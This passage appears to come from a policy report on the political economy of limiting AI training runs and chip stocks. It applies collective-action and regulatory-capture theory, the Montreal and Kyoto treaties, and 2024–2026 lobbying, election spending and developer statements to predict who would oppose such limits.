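The harms don't cancel out completely, because a chip freeze also reduces the use of existing models. It would leave criminals with less computing power for fraud and hacking, but it would do the same to the people who defend against those crimes. It would also slow the growth of data centres' demand for electricity and water. In the middle case, the freeze costs about $1.5 trillion more than the cap, so these extra benefits would have to be worth about $500 billion a year to make up the difference.

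## Concentrated and diffuse costs in the politics of regulation

The total cost of a limit is a poor guide to how much opposition it will meet. If a chip freeze cost a billion people $100 each a year, the total would be $100 billion a year, but few of them would write to a politician about it. A single company facing the same total loss would spend heavily to prevent it. Economists and political scientists have studied this difference since the 1960s, mostly in farming, trade and environmental policy, and their theories suggest who would oppose each kind of AI limit.

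### Why small groups organise more easily

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups usually won't act together to pursue a common interest, even when every member agrees on the goal. Scholars had previously assumed that they would. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer has no selfish reason to pay dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, because he gets the higher price whether or not he pays, and his own dues are too small to decide the result.

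Suppose a campaign costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. The member will pay for the campaign alone only if

F·V > C

With two identical firms, F is a half. With a million members, it is a millionth.

Nvidia was earning about $260 billion a year in profit in October 2026. If a chip freeze would halve that profit, a $50 million campaign that makes the freeze one percentage point less likely is worth $1.3 billion a year to Nvidia, or 26 times what the campaign costs. If a billion users would each lose $100 a year under the freeze, the same campaign is worth $1 billion a year to them in total, but only $1 a year to each user.

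Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to act alone, and "latent" if it is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. In groups of intermediate size, members may be able to bargain. A big company with a political interest that nobody else shares is a "group of one" and has no free riders. In unequal groups, the largest member tends to pay while the smaller ones benefit for free. Nvidia would therefore probably pay for much of any campaign against chip limits, and smaller chip designers would share the benefit.

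The evidence in Olson's book is old but fits the theory. Of 421 American trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly half the costs. According to Olson's dictionary entry, consumers have no comparable organisation in any major country.

Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders don't get. The American Farm Bureau grew to 466,000 members by 1921, largely because farmers who joined got priority access to government-funded technical advice. Most people who use AI don't belong to such a group. But cloud companies already have their customers' addresses and could mobilise those customers cheaply. A company that expected to lose from a limit might therefore organise its users to oppose it, though one that expected to profit from scarcity would have less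 reason to do so.

Olson also thought that small groups lose much of their advantage on questions that divide a whole country, where they face unions and other large organisations. American industries won many tax loopholes and tariffs, but business as a whole could not stop the growth of social welfare and progressive taxation. By the same reasoning, AI companies will probably have more influence over the technical definition of an AI chip than over a national debate about whether to limit AI.

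### Wilson's four types of politics

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, considered who benefits from a policy as well as who bears its costs. He developed his theory in *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book he edited. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he had sent students to study government agencies partly to test "capture" theory, which holds that agencies end up serving the industries they regulate.

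*Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews the book and sets out its four types of politics. The general examples in the table come from Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the last column applies the types to AI limits.

| Costs | Benefits | Type of politics | General example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated | Spread | Entrepreneurial | Closing tax loopholes | A high training cap |
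| Spread | Concentrated | Client | River and harbour projects | Free chip allowances for existing owners, paid for by users |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | Telecommunications rules | Chip sellers against chip owners over a freeze |
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian | Higher welfare spending | A freeze that raises everyone's prices to make everyone safer |

A high training cap fits the entrepreneurial type. Its direct costs fall on the few companies that train the largest models, while any reduction in risk benefits people everywhere. *Special Interest Politics*, from an OpenStax textbook, describes a similar case in which a pollution rule costs ten companies $8 million each and gives Americans an average benefit of $10 each. The total benefit is more than 40 times the cost, but the companies are likely to lobby harder than the public.

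The United States passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, even though Olson's theory, as the political scientist Melnick notes, easily leads to the conclusion that lawmakers will neglect clean air. Wilson explains such laws by arguing that a skilled campaigner or politician can rouse a public that would not have organised by itself, often after an accident or a scandal. Support for a training cap could likewise depend on a serious AI accident, and it might fade before negotiators agreed on the details.

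A limit on the stock of AI chips would impose concentrated costs on chipmakers, builders and power suppliers, and diffuse costs on millions of users, who would each lose a little. Some of the users' money would go to chip owners, so the benefits would be partly concentrated too. A low training cap would also affect more than one group, because under the MIRI draft every owner of a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would be subject to inspection.

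DeLong passes on an objection from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is a serious problem for a training cap, because its cost depends on how much of AI's value comes from better frontier models. The middle and high cases in the earlier illustration used 25 and 60 per cent. A software company can't easily decide how much to spend opposing a cap if it doesn't know whether it would lose customers or merely wait longer for a better model. Companies that sell chips can predict their losses from a freeze much more confidently, which gives them a further advantage over users.

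*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes Wilson's approach as marginalist because it classifies policies by how they change the distribution of costs and benefits. The approach probably suits a small change in a threshold better than a worldwide freeze, which could create new groups of winners and losers. Wilson wrote that a single explanation of regulation is "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease", and he thought the ideas officials bring to their work matter as well as economic interests.

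He also found that officials often care most about avoiding a catastrophe they would be blamed for. In DeLong's account, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration fears approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, more than delaying a drug that might have saved patients. An AI inspectorate would have a similar incentive. It would take the blame for approving a dangerous training run, but hardly anyone would notice if it held up a harmless university project for a year. The MIRI draft's approval rules could therefore be more burdensome in practice than on paper.

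### Companies that profit from regulation

Regulation can also help the companies it covers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit. He accepted that some rules hurt the companies they regulate, but considered them exceptions.

Stigler's example of American oil import quotas resembles a limit on chip stocks. The quotas raised what buyers paid by about $5 billion a year, although a cash payment of half that amount would have been worth as much to the industry. He thought refiners preferred quotas because new companies would have claimed a share of any cash subsidy, whereas quotas could be limited to existing companies. A tariff would have given the extra money to the government.

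A freeze that let current owners keep their chips would work like those quotas. Newcomers could not add to the supply, and existing owners would collect the scarcity rent. The smallest oil refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent, which Stigler attributes to the political strength of small firms. Smaller cloud companies might likewise do better under a freeze than their market share implies.

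In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist and then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such companies find allies. He pointed out that Baptists support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the legal shops have to close.

Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the Baptists' moral argument gives politicians a respectable reason to act, while the bootleggers, who profit, supply money and political help. Bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than about its purpose. They want legal shops to close on Sundays but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking.

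Logging limits in the American north-west are a closer parallel to chips. To protect the northern spotted owl, the government and the courts closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging in the early 1990s. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but it could sell its remaining timber at much higher prices. Its profit in the first quarter of 1992 was $86.6 million, up 81 per cent from a year earlier. Under a freeze, owners of existing chips would similarly benefit from higher prices.

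Under a chip limit, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, who support a rule on moral grounds, and chip owners could be the bootleggers, who profit from it. The owners would have good reason to support a freeze on new chips but oppose inspections or cuts to the existing stock. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by an economist who worked in several US administrations, finds such alliances everywhere, but finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. The theory doesn't show that a rule is bad, since the owl needed the forest regardless of who profited from protecting it.

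### What each industry stands to lose

The next table gives a rough judgement of each industry's stake under two strict limits: a worldwide freeze on installed chips, and a training cap at the current frontier without controls on research. A stake is small if it is less than about 5 per cent of the profit the industry could otherwise expect over the next few years, and large if it is more than about 25 per cent. For science, the percentages are of planned computing power instead of profit.

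| Industry | Freeze on installed chips | Training cap at the frontier | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designers | Very large loss | Small to medium loss | A freeze leaves only replacement sales, while a cap leaves inference |
| Foundries (chip factories) | Medium to large loss | Small loss | They can move some capacity to phones and computers |
| Memory makers | Large loss | Small loss | Ordinary memory is less profitable |
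| Cloud companies with many working chips | Gain on chips, loss of growth | Small loss or gain | Rents rise under a freeze but expansion stops |
| Cloud companies with debt and unfinished sites | Very large loss | Small to medium loss | They need new chips to repay lenders |
| Frontier developers | Large loss | Medium to large loss | They mostly rent chips, and a cap weakens their lead |
| Start-ups using other companies' models | Medium to large loss | Small to medium loss | Higher prices hurt them more than slower improvement |
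| Phone, computer and console makers | Small gain | Almost none | A freeze makes memory cheaper |
| Power suppliers | Medium loss | Small loss | They lose expected new customers |
| Public science | Medium loss | Small loss | Fixed budgets buy fewer chips |
| Banks and investors | Medium to large loss | Small to medium loss | Loans for unfinished sites are most at risk |

A freeze would hurt power suppliers because many American utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, and they would have less reason to build power stations and lines. They would still sell electricity to existing data centres. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), one H100 uses about as much power as an average home. By that measure, the 13 million H100-equivalents added in 2025 needed as much power as 13 million homes, though the real figure is lower because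 newer chips do more work per watt. Households might benefit from a freeze if it left more electricity for them, but their gains would be small and spread out.

Device makers are the clearest winners from a freeze, although each would gain only a little from cheaper memory. They would probably care more about getting their own chips exempted from the rules. If the limit covered all advanced chips, device makers would lose instead of gain, and would bring a much larger industry into the opposition.

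A lower training cap would raise costs most for start-ups and public science. At 10^24 FLOP, start-ups that train their own models could lose their whole business, and universities would need permission for ordinary experiments. These groups are smaller and poorer than frontier developers, but politicians may find them more sympathetic. An AI company could therefore weaken support for a low cap by centering its campaign on a university laboratory.

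### Where chip owners and chip sellers disagree

A freeze would create the sharpest conflict between companies that own chips and companies that sell them. At the capacity operating at the end of 2025, each $1 increase in the hourly rent of an H100 would transfer up to $140 billion a year from users to owners. The five US companies that own 71 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips would receive about $100 billion of it.

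Rents would have to rise by nearly $1.90 an hour for chip owners to gain as much as Nvidia's entire late-2026 profit. That is possible under a strict freeze, since the one-year contract price of an H100 was only $2.35 an hour in March 2026. But many owners would have to wait for existing contracts to expire before they could raise rents, and an owner that uses its own chips gains only if it can charge its customers more.

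The owners would not necessarily support a freeze. The largest cloud companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new capacity because they expected to profit from it. Under a freeze, they would save that money but lose the expected growth. A company that thought AI demand would grow very quickly might prefer to sell far more computing at a lower price. One that doubted its investments would pay off might privately welcome a rule that also stopped all its rivals from expanding.

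A single company can also have conflicting interests. Google designs AI chips, owns about a quarter of the world's supply of them, rents computing power to others and trains frontier models. A freeze would increase the value of its existing chips but restrict its newest models and chip designs. Its managers would have to decide which business mattered more. Nvidia's position is much simpler because its income depends on selling new chips.

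A production cap would divide the companies differently. Nvidia would sell fewer chips than it planned but could charge more for each one, so a cap at recent output might cost it little. Chip owners would still benefit from scarcity, though less than under a freeze. Nvidia would therefore have good reason to propose a high production cap if some hardware limit looked certain to pass.

### Bargaining with a few developers

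Only 12 developers had published models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A government planning a training cap could invite them all to one meeting, which would be impossible with the users of AI chips. With so few companies, negotiators can more easily find out what each one wants and whether it is keeping its promises, but the companies can also easily agree on a common position against the government.

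Developers would fight a cap on training runs less hard if their rivals faced the same cap. A better model earns revenue partly from new uses of AI and partly by taking rivals' customers, and if no company can train that model, no developer loses customers to it.

By the earlier formula, a developer's loss is its extra revenue after serving costs, minus the cost of developing the larger model. Suppose each developer could earn $2 billion from a model that costs $400 million to develop, and that serving costs take 60 per cent of revenue. If only one developer obeyed a cap, it would give up $800 million after serving costs but save $400 million in development, for a loss of $400 million. If half of the $2 billion would have come from rivals, a cap on every company would reduce each one's revenue by only $1 billion. That is $400 million after serving costs, the same amount each company would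 save by not developing the model, so the cap would cost them nothing.

The numbers are invented, but they show why companies might oppose a national cap and accept an international one. They also show why the leading company could still object to an international cap. A leader expects to gain more customers than it loses, so ending the race would hurt it more than it would hurt its rivals.

Stigler's theory suggests that leading developers would rather have rules that restrict new competitors than a simple cap on training runs. A cap lets smaller companies catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every large run would favour the leaders, who could afford it most easily. The leaders might also accept a very low cap if their existing models stayed in service and nobody else could legally match them. Free open models would limit the value of that protection, since customers could use those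 instead.

### The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

Two environmental treaties offer a partial test of these theories. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
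| --- | --- | --- |
| Producers | Five CFC makers in the United States and a few dozen at most worldwide | Thousands of fuel producers, as well as everyone who burns fuel |
| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Position of major companies | DuPont accepted international limits in 1986 | Most large coal and oil companies opposed it at first |
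| Outcome | Every UN member joined, and use of the original chemicals fell by about 99 per cent | The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and world carbon dioxide emissions kept rising |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used these cost and benefit estimates in a 2007 comparison of the treaties. The Montreal benefits cover more than a century and are largely avoided deaths from skin cancer, so they depend heavily on the value placed on future lives. Even allowing for a large error, the Montreal Protocol looked very good for the United States and the Kyoto Protocol looked expensive. That difference may explain the outcomes just as well as the number of producers does.

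DuPont, the largest CFC maker with about a quarter of world output, promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health. But in 1980 it helped set up an industry alliance against further regulation. In 1986 it accepted an international limit on growth in production, while still opposing deep cuts. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had confirmed ozone losses, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

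It seems more likely that having substitutes for CFCs made DuPont willing to accept the Montreal Protocol than that it made the company want a treaty. DuPont had stopped most of its work on substitutes in the early 1980s, and it resisted a full phase-out until the scientific evidence became very strong. Some writers still treat it as a bootlegger, a company that supports regulation because it will profit, since it expected to sell more expensive substitutes. DuPont did have a strong research programme, and an international treaty would also bind its foreign competitors.

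The treaty also created scarcity rent, the extra profit that comes from restricted supply. The US government gave CFC makers production allowances based on their past output, and prices rose as the allowances shrank. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to recover this profit. The rent went to producers because the treaty limited production. Under a freeze on installed AI chips, it would go to the chips' owners.

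The Kyoto Protocol also had bootleggers, supporters who would profit from it. Yandle, a critic of the protocol, describes how American maize growers used global warming to defend an ethanol subsidy and how sellers of natural gas stood to gain from limits on coal. Shell left an industry coalition against the protocol in 1998 and was promoting gas in countries with large coal reserves. These groups did not have enough influence to get the treaty through the US Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Support from businesses that would profit is evidently not enough when the opponents include whole industries and most voters fear higher energy bills.

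The number of companies involved doesn't fully explain the difference between the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol. Researchers have traced nearly two-thirds of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the 1750s to just 90 fuel and cement producers. The Montreal Protocol affected around 5,000 American businesses that used CFCs in goods and services worth $28 billion a year, according to an industry estimate. Those businesses eventually found affordable alternatives, but people who depended on coal and oil when Kyoto was adopted in 1997 had far fewer.

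A training cap resembles the Montreal Protocol in that there are few developers. Better training methods and longer reasoning at the time of use would also partly substitute for larger runs, if the rules allowed them. A chip freeze resembles Montreal in having few producers, but it resembles Kyoto in having many users who lack a good substitute. The MIRI draft would make substitutes harder to find under either limit, because it also restricts research into better methods and faster chips.

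### Comparing CFC sales with Nvidia's value

Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, suggested in his August 2025 talk that AI would be harder to restrict than CFCs because much more money is at stake. He put the CFC market at around $10 billion when countries agreed the Montreal Protocol, and Nvidia's market value at $4 trillion. He described the AI industry as roughly one and a half orders of magnitude (about 30 times) larger, but the two figures he gave differ by a factor of 400.

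The two figures also measure different things, since the CFC figure is one year's sales and a share price reflects all the profit that investors expect a company to make in future. Comparing yearly sales comes much closer to his conclusion. At the October 2026 rate, Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $430 billion a year, or 43 times his figure for CFCs. Prices in the United States have nearly tripled since 1987, so the ratio is about 15 after adjusting for inflation.

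Scher's CFC figure may be too high. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs in 1987 and made a quarter of world output, which implies a world market of only $2.4 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales would be about 60 times that, adjusted for inflation. Scher presented the comparison as rough, and his main point holds with any of these numbers.

A company cares more about how much of its own business is at risk than about the size of the market. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, while data centres brought in 93 per cent of Nvidia's in the quarter to October 2026. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but Nvidia has no other business of comparable size. Under a training cap, Google and Meta would be closer to DuPont's position, because they earn most of their money from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on having the best models, so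 they would have more reason to fight the cap.

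## Which industries have lobbied against each kind of limit

No industry has yet had to fight a binding cap on training runs or a worldwide limit on the stock of AI chips. Industries have instead lobbied against two weaker kinds of rule. These are laws that require extra safety measures from some developers based on how much computation they use in training, and export controls that restrict which countries may buy AI chips. AI developers, investors and technology trade groups have fought the safety laws hardest, and chip companies have fought the export controls hardest, though the industries involved have been divided over both.

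### Laws that apply above a training threshold

The laws in this table impose duties, not caps. None of them limits how much computation a developer may put into a model.

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Further condition | Main duties | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, yearly audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
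| SB 53, California | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Act, European Union | 10^25 | None | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Duties began in August 2025 |

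The biggest fight was over SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of any customer renting enough chips to train such a model.

The law's $100 million cost condition would have loosened it over time. At the March 2026 contract price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $132 million. If computing per dollar keeps growing 49 per cent a year, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about eight months and no longer be covered. A cap meant to hold AI below a fixed level of ability has to tighten over time.

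OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Meta and several investors said the law would discourage developers from publishing open models, because they cannot control what others do with them. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered. More than 100 employees of AI companies, some of which opposed the bill, signed a letter supporting it.

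Anthropic offered its support in return for amendments. Wiener dropped a planned state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the other opponents still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. He objected to the size threshold, arguing that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

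Many of the bill's opponents were far below the threshold, which hardly any model had passed even by mid-2025. Start-ups and their investors may have fought the bill because they built products on Meta's open models, or because they expected a later law to cover them too. Counting only the companies that a training rule directly covers would have badly underestimated the opposition.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Before it passed, he removed a requirement for outside audits and limited the more extensive duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they follow federal or European rules, and the final law lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard if California approves it. Andreessen Horowitz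 and several trade groups still preferred a single federal law.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. After heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a new text modelled on SB 53. The new text dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

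The European threshold came out of a dispute in 2023 over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. The French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models, and France, Germany and Italy backed them. The compromise put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a level that probably no European model had reached. Mistral has since crossed it. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year delay, but the European Commission went ahead with the duties for general-purpose models. Most large developers signed its voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta refused.

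Lobbyists in the two American states left the 10^26 threshold alone. They mostly got lawmakers to remove audits, large fines and powers to stop a release. This is a discouraging sign for a training cap, which would be almost entirely a power to stop training runs.

### Export controls on AI chips

Export controls redirect chips without capping the world total. IFP assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If none reached China, American AI companies would get 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance, the ratio would fall to about four. Total output would be the same in both cases as long as factories are running at full capacity.

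The AI Diffusion rule, issued by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, came closer to a limit on chip stocks than any other American rule. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, China and other rivals could buy nothing, and about 120 countries in the middle group could each import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million up to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s per country, with more available under special licences. The rule did not limit the stock in the United States or the 18 allies.

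Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule misguided, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed it out without consulting the industry. Oracle, which was expanding quickly abroad, called it one of the most destructive rules ever to hit American technology. Microsoft first said it could comply, since the largest cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation, but within weeks it was asking the new administration to loosen the limits on the middle group of countries. OpenAI suggested keeping the three groups and admitting more countries to the top one. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

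The GAIN AI Act divided chip sellers from chip buyers even more clearly. Senator Jim Banks wanted Nvidia to offer AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Anthropic, which both needed more chips, supported the bill, Microsoft publicly. Amazon's cloud business, which also needed more chips, reportedly backed it in private. Nvidia led the campaign against the bill with White House support, and it was dropped from the 2025 defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks says that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Weeks later the administration allowed sales of the H200 to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

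Nvidia did much worse in 2026. Three bills were moving through Congress together:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to carry location tracking or some other check on where they are.
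- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the administration in September to remove or soften these measures, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026), published on a small AI news site. The White House added wording about overseas data centres to one bill and gave technical advice on another, but endorsed none of the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

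Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put all three bills in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The companies won some changes. An early version of the Match Act would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the later text lets it do so with American permission. Eastland also reports that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week of Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Nvidia may have expected to lose a vote on tracking and offered a version of the rule it could accept.

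Chip companies would probably resist a worldwide freeze harder than they have in these fights, because it would reduce their sales everywhere. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to October were about 2 per cent of its revenue. ASML expected China to provide around 20 per cent of its sales for the year.

### Lobbying budgets

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In their filings, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026).

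Those last three figures add up to $5.8 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia reporting under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic report under the lobbying law. If the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are right, the higher total implies that Nvidia spent about $3.9 million.

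The growth in lobbying spending is clearer than its level. By POGO's count, the three companies spent 61 per cent more than in the same quarter of 2025. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024, before the Diffusion rule, and about $6 million in 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026.

The totals don't show how much companies spent on any one rule. Anthropic's filing covers the AI Overwatch Act, but also children's online safety and a bill to make data centres pay for electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests and on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Companies can also lobby through trade associations. In the first quarter, 11 technology companies and their associations spent a combined $20 million, according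 to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

These sums are very small for the companies. Even $3.9 million is only 0.006 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly profit. The $5 million that Banks says Nvidia spent against his bill equals about five hours of its late-2026 sales to China.

### The November 2026 elections

AI companies' founders and investors put far more into elections, through super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate). One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. An opposing network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million,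 and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

| Network | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, overstate Leading the Future's success because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that, a week before the vote, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

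The two networks' main contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, where they spent about $21 million for or against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. He lost. His defeat would frighten many legislators, but it also hurt the network that opposed him. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and another large donor, Ron Conway, later distanced himself from the group.

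The pro-industry side did badly in the November elections. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a seat her party normally holds easily. Voters elected Wiener to the House, along with Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Crypto and AI groups had spent money in 12 of the competitive races called by the next morning, and their side lost nine of them, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. This result reflects crypto more than AI, since the main crypto group alone spent $166 million.

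These results support only limited conclusions. The two networks mainly disagreed about safety duties and whether federal law should override state law, and neither campaigned for a training cap or a chip freeze. Voters also had many other reasons to choose Democrats. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, AI legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and a well-funded group can block a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it.

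### The developers' statements of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

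In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI progress to slow now. It proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, having industry and democratic governments set the pace together, and coordinating with China while keeping export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but President Trump was sceptical.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no limit on chips or training, so Nvidia could sign without risking sales.

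On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under these principles, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

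According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei considered limits on computation but preferred to have a qualified agency stop models that pass a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. He gave no values for these thresholds.

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they could control one level before moving to the next. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) compares the two plans. OpenAI's plan did not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Its suggested measure was perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently.

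| Statement | What it supports | Binding if adopted? | Limit on FLOP or chips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff statement, July | Tools for slowing down later | No | No |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls and outside audits | No | No |
| Amodei, November | Power to block models, and a waiting period | Yes | No |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Adjustable limit on ability | Unclear | No |

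So by early December two leading developers wanted some kind of slowdown, but neither had asked for a training cap as defined here. Amodei also rejected a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

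Jensen Huang did not agree that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, said that people must never accept handing society over to AI. Neither his remark nor Zhao's signature committed Meta to a limit.

### Whether leading developers would gain from a slowdown

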